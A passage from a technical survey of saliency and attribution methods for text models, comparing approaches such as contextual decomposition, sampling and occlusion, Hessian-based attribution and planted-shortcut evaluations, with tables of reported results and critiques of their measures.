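Their argument for context independence starts from game theory, which defines the surplus from combining two words as the importance of the pair minus the importance of each word on its own. In our example this is −1 − (0 + 1) = −2, which is the coefficient of the interaction. Gradient-times-input can't be used for the separate scores, because the −1 it gives "good" already reflects the "not" beside it. Subtracting its word scores of −2 and −1 from the pair's −1 would give a surplus of +2, as though combining the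 words had made the text more positive.

The problem with this argument is that it changes what the score explains. Someone who wants to know why a classifier rejected a particular review may well want the score of "good" in that review, next to that "not". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns the task into a form of global explanation, which describes how a model treats a phrase in general.

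### Contextual decomposition

An earlier method, contextual decomposition, is meant to isolate a phrase's contribution within a single sentence. Murdoch and colleagues introduced it for LSTMs in 2018, and Singh and colleagues extended it to other networks in 2019. It splits every internal vector into two parts, β for what comes from the phrase alone and γ for everything that involves other words, and carries both forward to the output. The phrase's score is the part of the logit that comes from the final β.

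A weighted sum is easy to split because each part passes through the weights separately. Where the network multiplies two numbers, the method keeps the product of their β parts and drops the products that involve γ. In the "not good" example, when the phrase is "good", the value of *n* comes entirely from outside the phrase, so the method drops the interaction and returns 1. It gives "not" 0 and "not good" −1, which yields the correct surplus of −2.

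The trouble comes from nonlinear functions such as ReLU or tanh. Leaving out the bias, contextual decomposition passes β through a function σ as

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\right]$$

which averages the phrase's effect with the other words present and its effect without them. Jin and colleagues point out that γ is still in the formula. If σ is a ReLU and β = 2, the phrase keeps its full contribution of 2 when γ = 0, but only 1 when γ = −3. The same phrase therefore scores differently in different sentences, although the purpose of β was to exclude the rest of the sentence. The 2019 extension simplifies the formula to σ(β) but divides each layer's bias between β and γ in proportion to their size, which brings the context back in.

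### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues propose removing the influence of the context by averaging over many contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", their sampling-and-occlusion method does the following:

1. It replaces the words near "very" with alternatives drawn from a language model trained on the same kind of text.
2. It runs the classifier on the new sentence, and again with padding in place of "very".
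3. It records the difference between the two outputs and averages the differences over all the samples.

In their experiments, they used 20 samples and replaced 10 words around the phrase. Words further away stay unchanged, so the phrase's score is independent only of the words near it.

Suppose "not" appears in a tenth of the contexts sampled for "good", and "good" appears in three tenths of those sampled for "not". Then "good" scores 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 and "not" scores −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, while the whole phrase "not good" scores −1. The table compares this with the other methods.

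| Method | "not" | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, summed | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sampling and occlusion | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1 |

The last two methods score one word as positive, the other as nearly neutral or mildly negative, and the combination as negative, which is how most people would describe the phrase. They take much more computation than gradient-times-input, which needs one forward and one backward pass. With 20 samples, each score needs 40 runs of the classifier. A 20-word sentence with a binary parse tree has 39 words and phrases to score, so it needs 1,560 runs, not counting the sampling.

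Jin and colleagues experimented with LSTMs and BERT. On film-review sentences from SST-2, they compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear classifier that ignores word order, and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of those phrases. The table shows the correlations.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the phrase from its sentence | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
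| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Contextual decomposition, 2019 version | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling and occlusion did best on BERT, and adding sampling to contextual decomposition almost doubled its correlation for phrases. However, GradSHAP, an additive relative of integrated gradients, beat both older versions of contextual decomposition on phrases and nearly matched the sampled version. This suggests that a non-additive method doesn't necessarily score phrases well. The comparison didn't include plain gradient-times-input.

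Neither measure tests faithfulness. A linear classifier gives a word the same coefficient in every sentence, so comparing scores with its coefficients favours scores that ignore context. Human ratings describe the phrase, not how the model used it. Jin and colleagues also asked people which explanations would make them trust the model. On SST-2, people ranked sampling and occlusion significantly above GradSHAP and the 2019 version of contextual decomposition, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

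The advantage also varied with the data. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, running the model on each word by itself gave a correlation of 0.79 with the linear coefficients, slightly higher than the 0.77 for sampling and occlusion.

### Gradient methods for groups and interactions

First-order effects add, so a gradient at one point can't give a phrase a score that differs from the sum of its words' scores, however we group the words. A gradient method needs gradients from several points, or second derivatives, to capture that difference.

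Sikdar and colleagues (2021) use gradients to score groups of words directly and build the scores up a parse tree, so "not good" can have its own score before it joins "film". Following the tree also reduces the number of groups to score, since a binary tree over 20 words contains 19 phrases, while there are 190 possible runs of two or more neighbouring words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cites this work for the point that single-token scores miss interactions. In her example, a fact-checking model must match "Rodney" in a claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, and highlighting both names doesn't show whether the model connected them.

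Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, bring second derivatives to generative language models. They prove that summed gradients misstate the effect of a set of tokens by exactly half the Hessian term, evaluated somewhere between the masked and the real text. In the "not good" example that error is 2. Their method scores token *i* as

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

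Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that flows to the word being predicted, and $S_i$ measures the curvature of that word's log-probability. $I_i$ measures how far the model's next-word probabilities shift when the token is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default and are unrelated to the β and γ of contextual decomposition.

HETA scores single tokens, so you still have to pool the scores for "not" and "good" to get one for the phrase. Its scores are never negative, so they don't show which words counted against the prediction. The curvature term also misses the interaction in our example. In the formula that Pramanik and colleagues compute, $S_i$ uses only second derivatives with respect to the token's own embedding. These are zero for both words in *g* − 2*ng*, which is linear in each word separately. Their theoretical appendix defines $S_i$ with the token's whole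 row of the Hessian, which would include the mixed derivative and give each word a curvature of 2.

An inactive ReLU has a gradient and a second derivative of zero, although Pramanik and colleagues motivate the Hessian partly with these flat regions. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the slope and the curvature at −10 are both about 0.000045. If HETA assigns credit to a token in a flat region, most of that credit probably comes from masking.

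They compared HETA with plain token gradients, though not with gradient-times-input. For each method, they replaced the internal contributions of the highest-ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the rank correlation between the scores and these drops was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. On LLaMA-3.1 (70 billion parameters), it was 0.75 and 0.40.

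The curvature (Hessian) term may not explain much of this advantage. In a related test on four models, Pramanik and colleagues transplanted evidence into a distractor text and checked whether any of the five highest-scoring tokens lay in that evidence. The success rate was 0.86 for full HETA, 0.77 without the Hessian term, 0.73 without the masking term and 0.70 without the attention term.

The size of HETA's lead depends heavily on the measure. On GPT-J, it scored more than five times as high as integrated gradients (10.3 against 1.87) in a test that perturbs tokens in proportion to their scores. In a standard deletion test on the same dataset, HETA scored 0.60, integrated gradients 0.52, and GiLOT, another recent method, 0.59.

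Some of the reported numbers are also hard to accept. One alignment measure subtracts the share of the score on irrelevant text from the share on relevant text, so it can't exceed 1, yet HETA's values run from 4.25 to 5.10. The runtime for 1,000 texts on GPT-J is 455 seconds at both 512 and 1,024 tokens. Masking every token separately at the longer length would take about a million forward passes at more than 2,000 a second, which is implausibly fast for a model of this size on the single A100 graphics processor used.

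Pramanik and colleagues put the extra runtime at about 1.4 times that of gradient-based or perturbation-based methods. A faster version approximates the Hessian and works on windows of 512 tokens. They report that at 1,024 tokens it cuts runtime from 455 to 245 seconds and memory from 53 to 32 gigabytes, while the deletion score falls from 0.61 to 0.58. They acknowledge that even this version is slower than gradient-only methods on very long texts.

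### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

An explanation can show which parts of the input interact, instead of giving a phrase one score. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three kinds of highlights on the same inputs: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans. The inputs in both of its tasks have two parts, and every pair connects one part to the other. In SNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in FEVER, it predicts whether evidence supports a claim.

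They fine-tuned BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder model, and produced each kind of highlight separately with integrated gradients, attention weights, and Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens. To find spans, they treated the token-pair scores as links in a network and used a clustering algorithm to group strongly linked tokens. They scored each span pair by averaging the token-pair scores inside it.

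Three span pairs contain far more words than three tokens, so Sun and colleagues matched the number of distinct tokens before comparing. Two datasets, two models and three techniques gave 12 comparisons.

- When they masked the highlighted tokens, single tokens changed the prediction most often in 7 comparisons and token pairs in 5. Span pairs never came first.
- When they kept only the highlighted tokens, span pairs preserved the prediction best in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3. On FEVER, however, neither kind of pair reliably beat random selection.
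- When they trained a second model to imitate the first with the highlights as hints, span pairs helped most in 9 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F-score.

The first two results are compatible. Spans include neighbouring words that the model may not need, so masking those words wastes part of the allowance. But the same words may help the model process a text when almost everything else has been removed.

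Sun and colleagues also measured how well the highlighted tokens matched those that people had marked. These are the average precision scores, in percent, for BERT with highlights from integrated gradients:

| Highlight | SNLI | SNLI, random | FEVER | FEVER, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 70.7 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| Token pairs | 73.2 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| Span pairs | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 67.5 |

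Both kinds of pairs look better than single tokens on FEVER and SNLI. On FEVER, the pairs beat random selection by almost five points. On SNLI, all three did slightly worse than random selection, so their ranking there is weak evidence.

These results concern how tokens are grouped. They don't measure non-additive importance, because a span pair's score is an average of smaller scores and can't capture an effect that appears only when the whole phrase is present. The study shows that connected spans can be more useful than single tokens to someone trying to predict a model's behaviour, even when masking single tokens does more damage to the model's prediction.

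### When adding is good enough

Simple summing takes much less computation than sampling and occlusion. One forward and one backward pass produce a dot product for every token, and scoring any phrase, sentence or paragraph then takes only addition. A developer with a 2,000-token prompt can try several ways of dividing it without running the model again. Sampling and occlusion would need another 40 runs for every new span.

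The sum is also accurate if the words act nearly independently and the output changes almost linearly as any single word's embedding shrinks. Pramanik and colleagues derive a similar condition for their scores, which approximately add up when the mixed second derivatives between different tokens are small.

Jin and colleagues found that replacing more of the words around a phrase improved their scores at first, but the improvement levelled off as the window of replaced words grew. They had expected this because they thought words usually don't interact with words far away. If so, adding scores across separate sentences of a review is safer than adding them within "not good". This evidence comes from sentiment classifiers, and a language model that combines a rule at the start of a prompt with a question at the end could behave very differently.

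When only a few phrases matter, running the model once more for each, with the phrase's embeddings replaced by zeros, gives the effect that the sum is supposed to estimate. In our example, that effect is −1, while the sum is −3. Two further runs, each removing one word, would show that the single-word scores are correct and that the error comes from the interaction. The Hessian correction for one phrase is also practical to compute, because automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by a single vector in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes, without building the full matrix.

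Neither check identifies which tokens interact. A 2,000-token prompt has almost two million pairs of tokens. Two words that determine an answer only in combination, like the two-token shortcuts researchers plant in test data, may also be far apart.

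## Tests in which the important words are known

If researchers control the data, they can make a model depend on particular words and then check whether a saliency method ranks those words first. In Sushil and colleagues' sepsis documents, for example, a few keywords determined each label. The hard part is making sure that the model uses the intended words and no others.

Human annotators can miss words that a model relies on, so their markings are not a reliable answer key. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts. Eleven of those are in posts about electronics, so a topic classifier probably learns to treat the name as a sign of electronics. One of the methods tested in the paper highlighted the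 name, but a human annotator had not marked it. Scoring the method against the annotator would count a probably correct highlight as a mistake.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues built two tests that need no annotators. For the first, they cut documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time. A hybrid document might contain sentences from posts about electronics, medicine and Middle East politics. If a classifier labels it "medicine", the evidence should lie in a sentence from a medical post. In this test, called the pointing game, a saliency method scores a hit if its highest-scoring word comes from such a sentence. They ran it on newsgroup posts on 20 topics and on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative.

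In the second test, a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. After "the children with the telescope", the verb should be plural because of "children", even though "telescope" is closer. When the network predicts correctly, the method gets a hit if it gives the subject the highest score.

They trained an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a convolutional network, and two networks that combine convolution with a recurrent step. All but the convolutional network were also used in the grammar test. The table shows the share of hits for some of these networks, with the logit as the output to explain.

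| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | .70 | .66 | .22 | .21 | .27 | .27 |
| L2 norm | .67 | .68 | .25 | .79 | .48 | .63 |
| L2 norm of path-averaged gradients | .69 | .70 | .26 | .82 | .69 | .68 |
| Dot product | .81 | .86 | .59 | .89 | .81 | .73 |
| Integrated gradients | .85 | .87 | .60 | .89 | .90 | .78 |
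| LRP | .91 | .86 | .79 | .89 | .90 | .86 |

The dot product beat the L2 norm in all 14 combinations of network and task. It also matched LRP on the convolutional network, as expected, because the two methods are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks.

Averaging the gradients along a path from zero vectors improved the dot product in 10 of the 14 combinations. The largest gains came in the grammar test with the two mixed networks, from .62 to .87 and from .56 to .84. Without averaging, the dot product did worse on these networks than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb (.67). Averaging hardly helped the LSTM on newsgroups. Poerner and colleagues had expected a bigger gain there because they suspected saturation, and they suggest that 50 steps along the path may have been too few.

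Explaining the logit usually worked at least as well as explaining the probability. The exception was Yelp, where the dot product scored higher on all five networks when it explained the probability (.95 instead of .86 on the convolutional network). The classifiers had a separate logit for each class, and with two classes the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. A network can therefore respond to praise by lowering the negative logit, which the gradient of the positive logit would not show.

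The hybrid-document test assumes that the evidence lies in a sentence from a document with the right label. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, because a positive review may contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. The grammar test has exceptions too. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a good reason to expect a plural verb, but it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors make the absolute scores unreliable but don't invalidate comparisons between methods.

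That defence only works if the errors affect all methods equally, and they probably don't. Suppose a classifier labels a mixed Yelp document positive, and the document contains "terrible" from a negative review. The classifier may well be more sensitive to "terrible" than to any other word, in which case the gradient norm ranks it first, which counts as a miss. Poerner and colleagues say the norm does poorly because it doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The test therefore shows that the dot product is better at finding support for the predicted class, but not that the norm is a bad measure of sensitivity.

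Methods are also hard to tell apart on Yelp. A classifier tends to choose the label that most of the ten sentences share, so even a randomly chosen word counts as a hit about two thirds of the time.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues removed much of this doubt by planting the evidence themselves. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, here written #0 and #1, and made them determine the label in one of three ways:

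- **Single token:** #0 means the label is 0, and #1 means it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To create an example, they took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, whatever the text originally expressed. A positive review containing #0 could be labelled negative. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some real texts without changing the label, so that #0 alone would not predict the label.

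The two-token rules imitate ratings such as "7 out of 10", where the order and closeness of the words matter.

The three rules were applied to three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. This gave nine tests each for BERT and a bidirectional LSTM.

Two checks showed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less. Bastings and colleagues also tried test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

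These checks are very convincing for the single-token rule but less so for the other two. A model that used #0 and #1 but ignored the context token would also score 100% on texts that all contain the complete shortcut. Training texts that contain only one of the planted tokens discourage this, but the reported accuracies don't rule it out. A method that finds only one of the two planted tokens may therefore be partly right about what the model uses.

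### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has one token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. If it has two, precision is the average share of those two tokens that rank in the top two, so a method that always finds only one of them scores .5. A random ranking scored at most .10. The integrated gradients results in the table use the logit, 1,000 steps, and a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and zero vectors for the LSTM.

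| Test | BERT, L2 norm | BERT, dot product | BERT, integrated gradients | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, dot product | LSTM, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | .99 | .29 | .71 | .95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, context | .99 | .58 | .58 | .50 | .76 | .72 |
| SST-2, ordered | 1.00 | .31 | .71 | .51 | .92 | .83 |
| IMDB, single | .99 | .59 | .99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, context | .87 | .35 | .64 | .50 | .35 | .67 |
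| IMDB, ordered | .96 | .50 | .61 | .52 | .81 | .79 |
| Toxicity, single | .99 | .41 | .70 | .37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | .99 | .43 | .50 | .54 | .68 | .95 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 1.00 | .47 | .47 | .56 | .88 | .95 |

Bastings and colleagues found that on BERT, the gradient norm identified nearly all the planted tokens, with no difference between L1 and L2, but gradient-times-input scored only .29 to .59. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input was perfect for single tokens, while the norm usually found just one token of a pair. The LSTM results agree with those of Poerner and colleagues, but on BERT the two methods rank in the opposite order.

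Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which would help explain why the norm does better on BERT than on the LSTM. They don't test this idea, and they don't explain why gradient-times-input fails on BERT.

Success with one rule didn't guarantee success with another, even for the same model. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient-times-input had a precision of 1.00 for the single token but .35 for the token in context. Its mean rank for the token in context, meaning how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens, was 212, worse than the 161 a random order would have given.

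On BERT, when gradient-times-input didn't rank the planted token first, it usually ranked it near the bottom. For single tokens in SST-2, it ranked the planted token first in 29% of the sentences, yet the mean rank was 17, so the token's rank in the other 71% averaged between 23 and 24. The sentences average only 20 tokens, although BERT's word pieces and special tokens make its inputs somewhat longer. IMDB has the same pattern. When the planted token wasn't first, its rank averaged about 257 in reviews of roughly 200 tokens.

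The most negative scores are at the bottom of a signed ranking, so gradient-times-input may have given the planted token a large score most of the time, but often with the wrong sign. The absolute dot product might have done much better on BERT, but Bastings and colleagues did not test it. A developer who uses signed scores on a BERT classifier should at least look at both ends of the ranking.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision on BERT as gradient-times-input in all nine tests, and its mean ranks differed by at most one place. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't change this, and neither did explaining the probability instead of the logit. If scaling all the input vectors together leaves the output unchanged, the two methods must rank the tokens identically, because the gradients along the path differ only by a factor that all tokens share. BERT's first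 LayerNorm makes the output almost independent of the scale of the summed embeddings. But the paper doesn't specify whether the gradients are for the summed embeddings or for the token embeddings alone, so this is only a possible explanation.

For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered much more than the number of steps. With padding tokens and the logit, its precision on BERT in SST-2 was .79 for single tokens but .14 for ordered pairs. With mask tokens, both scores were .71. LIME improved when the number of masked copies rose from 100 to 1,000, and it usually worked better when words were replaced with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because their fine-tuning used the unknown token but never the mask token. With its best settings on BERT, LIME scored between .59 and 1.00, better than gradient-times-input in every test but usually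 worse than the norm.

These numbers come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little. The gap between .99 and .29 is so large that this hardly matters, although another run could have changed the sign of some scores.

The planted tokens are also unusual words, because they were new to the vocabulary and the models learned their embeddings only from the artificial examples and the texts with lone tokens. This may affect gradient-times-input more than the gradient norm, since gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. It may therefore rank #0 better or worse than it would rank an ordinary word such as "terrible".

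### Averaging the gradient

The gradient mean did badly throughout, with a precision of .34 to .46 on BERT and .20 to .60 on the LSTM. The norm of the same gradients scored .87 to 1.00 on BERT. Averaging lets positive and negative components cancel, so a gradient with a large norm can have a mean near zero.

Bastings and colleagues use this to explain a poor result in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, by Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021). According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged over the embedding dimensions for both gradients and integrated gradients on BERT, and found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

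This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for two things. Bastings and colleagues also tested the gradient mean on single tokens in SST-2, where it found the shortcut 41 to 43% of the time, about three times as often. For integrated gradients, averaging the products over dimensions ranks tokens in the same order as summing them, so using the mean would do no harm if the scores were computed that way. Differences in the data, the models or the baseline may also have contributed.

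### Fully artificial tests

Researchers can be even surer of what a model uses when the whole test is artificial. Bastings and colleagues mention two examples. Arras and colleagues' *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) used fully synthetic data, and Hao's *Evaluating Attribution Methods Using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) used networks whose workings are known from the start.

Bastings and colleagues object that conclusions from such tests may not carry over to real datasets, and that the models tested differ substantially from the ones people normally use. They use a mixture of real and planted examples instead. This gives less certainty about how the model works inside, but the model is an ordinary BERT classifier that also has to handle real reviews.

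### Shortcuts in real data

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a shortcut that was real rather than planted, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a rating. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the test reviews with gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random tokens.

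The classifier didn't always depend on the rating, so these numbers don't imply failure rates of 36% and 22%. Deleting the rating changed the prediction in only 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the most contrary rating possible (a 1 in positive reviews, a 10 in negative ones) changed it in only 38%. In many of the other reviews, the text may have been enough to determine the prediction, and a faithful map could reasonably have ranked the rating below the top five. The right answer therefore varies from review to review, unlike in tests with planted shortcuts, where we know that the token decided the label.

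Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, compared the two situations directly. To find shortcuts without reading thousands of heat maps, they kept the five vocabulary items with the highest gradient L2 norms in a BERT classifier for each text, then grouped texts with similar lists. They first tried this on SST-2 with a planted two-token rule. One group contained all 227 texts with the shortcut and no others.

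They then took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". In the best group, 98% of the reviews had ratings, but the group included only half of the 245. Most of the missing reviews had one digit or none among their top five tokens. Ebert and colleagues conclude that real patterns are subtler than planted ones and determine the label less strictly. The method still revealed that the shortcut existed, which might be all a developer needs, but it could not reliably list the affected reviews.

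Highlighting words can't reveal some shortcuts. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may just check whether they share words. It might decide that "the banker is in a tall building" implies "the banker is tall". Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so even a perfect method would highlight ordinary words without showing that the model relies on the overlap. They instead used a hybrid method that finds the training examples with the most influence on a prediction and highlights words in those examples.

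In another test of these tools, nine graduate students who worked on similar models looked at misclassified film reviews and tried to name the planted shortcut words that had misled the classifier. They identified 31.6% of the words with integrated gradients, 47.0% with the hybrid method, and 3.7% when they saw only the influential training examples, without highlighting. The study was small, but it suggests that people often fail to recognise a shortcut even with a saliency map.

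### A deciding example in a prompt

Researchers usually can't retrain a large language model from scratch on planted data, but they can plant the evidence in the prompt. Ye and colleagues did this with prompts containing 10, 50 or 100 worked examples. Nearly all the examples fit two rules, and one example shows which rule is right. Turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. If the model then solves a new case correctly, the deciding example should rank first, or at least in the top two, since the model has to combine it with one of the others.

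They fine-tuned six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks, and kept only the cases that the models solved. They compared the L1 norm, the dot product, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline. For the first two, they differentiated the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the answer that the wrong rule gives.

The norm usually did best of the three, and integrated gradients did worst in all six tasks. This resembles the BERT results more than the LSTM ones. Ye and colleagues argue that multiplying by the embedding makes the score depend on the embedding's length, which mostly reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency. Those properties don't help when the examples consist of single letters and random words. But even the norm was unreliable, and no method worked well in three tasks about simple sentences.

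The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. But on the smallest Gemma model, they did about as well or better when the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples, even though there were more wrong examples to choose from. By contrast, asking the models to name the most informative example worked better with larger models and worse with longer prompts.

This design also has a problem with its answer key. Removing the deciding example should make the task unsolvable, so a method that removes each example in turn should always find it. But in four of the five tasks with competing rules, this method ranked the deciding example first in only 50 to 56% of cases on the smallest Gemma model. Ye and colleagues investigated this and found that the model had default rules.

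In one task, the model has to choose between copying the letter at a fixed position and copying the odd letter out. Without the example that decides between the two rules, it answered 98% of questions correctly when the position rule was right and 0.5% when the odd-letter rule was right. So in about half the prompts, it would have given the right answer without that example. A saliency method that ranks the example low in those prompts may be describing the model accurately. It would be fairer to score only the prompts in which removing the example changes the answer.

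### Context against memory

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by making the prompt contradict the answer the model gives from memory. For example, a model answers "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The prompt then includes a passage that puts the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage. With two passages that name different cities, the answer also shows which passage the model used. Other versions of the test add an irrelevant passage with a distracting answer.

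They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The only gradient method was integrated gradients, with a baseline of padding tokens and 10 steps. The other methods were removing one token at a time, attention weights from the last layer, and a new method called MechLight, which displays the attention weights of the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative.

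Integrated gradients gave very different results for different questions:

- **Did the model use the passage or its memory?** The five highest scores removed only about 9% of the uncertainty in the conflicting-passage test. Removing tokens one at a time achieved 19.8%, and MechLight 16.5%.
- **Which of two passages did it use?** The used passage ranked hardly any higher than the unused one.
- **Which token holds the answer?** Here integrated gradients came second. With one conflicting passage, the median of its average reciprocal ranks was .310, compared with .345 for MechLight and .175 for removing tokens. A reciprocal rank of .33 corresponds to third place.

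These results are compatible because the scores can rank "Ankara" highly within a prompt and still look much the same when the model ignores the passage and answers "Newport". Seeing "Ankara" highlighted is therefore not proof that the model relied on the passage.

Part of MechLight's advantage on the first two questions may come from its design. It chooses a head that favours the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and a head that favours the remembered answer when it didn't. Its highlights therefore depend on whether the model used the passage, which is what the test is meant to recover from them. Integrated gradients explains whichever answer the model gave, but it doesn't explicitly compare the two answers.

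A passage's position also affected the results. In long prompts with two passages, integrated gradients and token removal favoured the later passage, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. This bias remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. They can't tell how much of it comes from the methods and how much from the models, which may give more weight to certain positions.

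They also examined 50 failures per dataset in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was missing from the top five tokens. In short passages, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words such as "The". In longer ones, they fell on names and descriptions near the answer. In both, the highlights sometimes concentrated on question words such as "What" or "Who".

The study leaves out gradient norms and plain gradient-times-input, so it can't show whether the BERT results hold for generative models. Its settings may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues found that zero vectors consistently worked better than padding tokens as the baseline on the smallest Gemma model. The 10 steps are also few compared with the 100 or 1,000 that Bastings and colleagues used.

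Plain gradient-times-input did far better than chance in Achtibat and colleagues' question-answering test. However, the texts in that test didn't contradict what the models had memorized, so a model could have produced the answer from memory without using the text.

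## Tests that remove or replace the highlighted text

Researchers can test a saliency method on an ordinary model and text by removing the highest-scoring words and seeing whether the prediction changes. This has become a common way to compare methods because it requires no annotation and works with almost any model. With planted evidence, researchers know which words should score highest, but they have to train a model or write prompts for the purpose.

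### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

In the earlier example, "not a good film", the dot product ranks "not" first. Using invented numbers, the classifier gives the negative class a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.10 when "not" is deleted, and 0.60 when only "not" is kept. The comprehensiveness of the one-word highlight is the fall in probability when it is deleted, which is 0.80. Its sufficiency is the fall when only the highlight is kept, which is 0.30. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on those words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

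Both measures depend on how many words count as highlighted. A deletion curve avoids that choice by removing all the words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest:

| Words removed | Left, by dot product | Probability | Left, by L2 norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not a good film | 0.90 | not a good film | 0.90 |
| 1 | a good film | 0.10 | not good film | 0.88 |
| 2 | good film | 0.08 | good film | 0.08 |
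| 3 | good | 0.12 | film | 0.45 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

If we plot the probability against the share of words removed, the area under the curve is 0.25 for the dot product and 0.53 for the norm. A smaller area is better here, but a larger area is better in papers that plot the drop in the output instead. Insertion tests, such as Ali and colleagues' activation test, start from an empty or masked text and restore the words.

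The norm does worse mainly because it ranks "a" first. It also ranks "good" above "film", because a norm can't show that "good" counts against the prediction, and deleting "good" raises the probability again. Deletion curves therefore favour signed scores, provided the signs are right.

A deletion curve uses only the order of the scores. Infidelity, one of the measures in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also tests their size. It compares the change the scores predict with the actual change for many random alterations of the text, and averages the squared errors. The dot products predict that zeroing "not" and "good" together would lower the logit by 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If it actually fell by 0.50, the squared error would be 0.09.

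### Early results on classifiers and translation

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* ran deletion tests on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (27 tokens on average), classifying film reviews (835 tokens) and classifying tweets (about 20 tokens). The study masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how far performance fell at each step. It also tested random scores to identify methods that did no better than chance.

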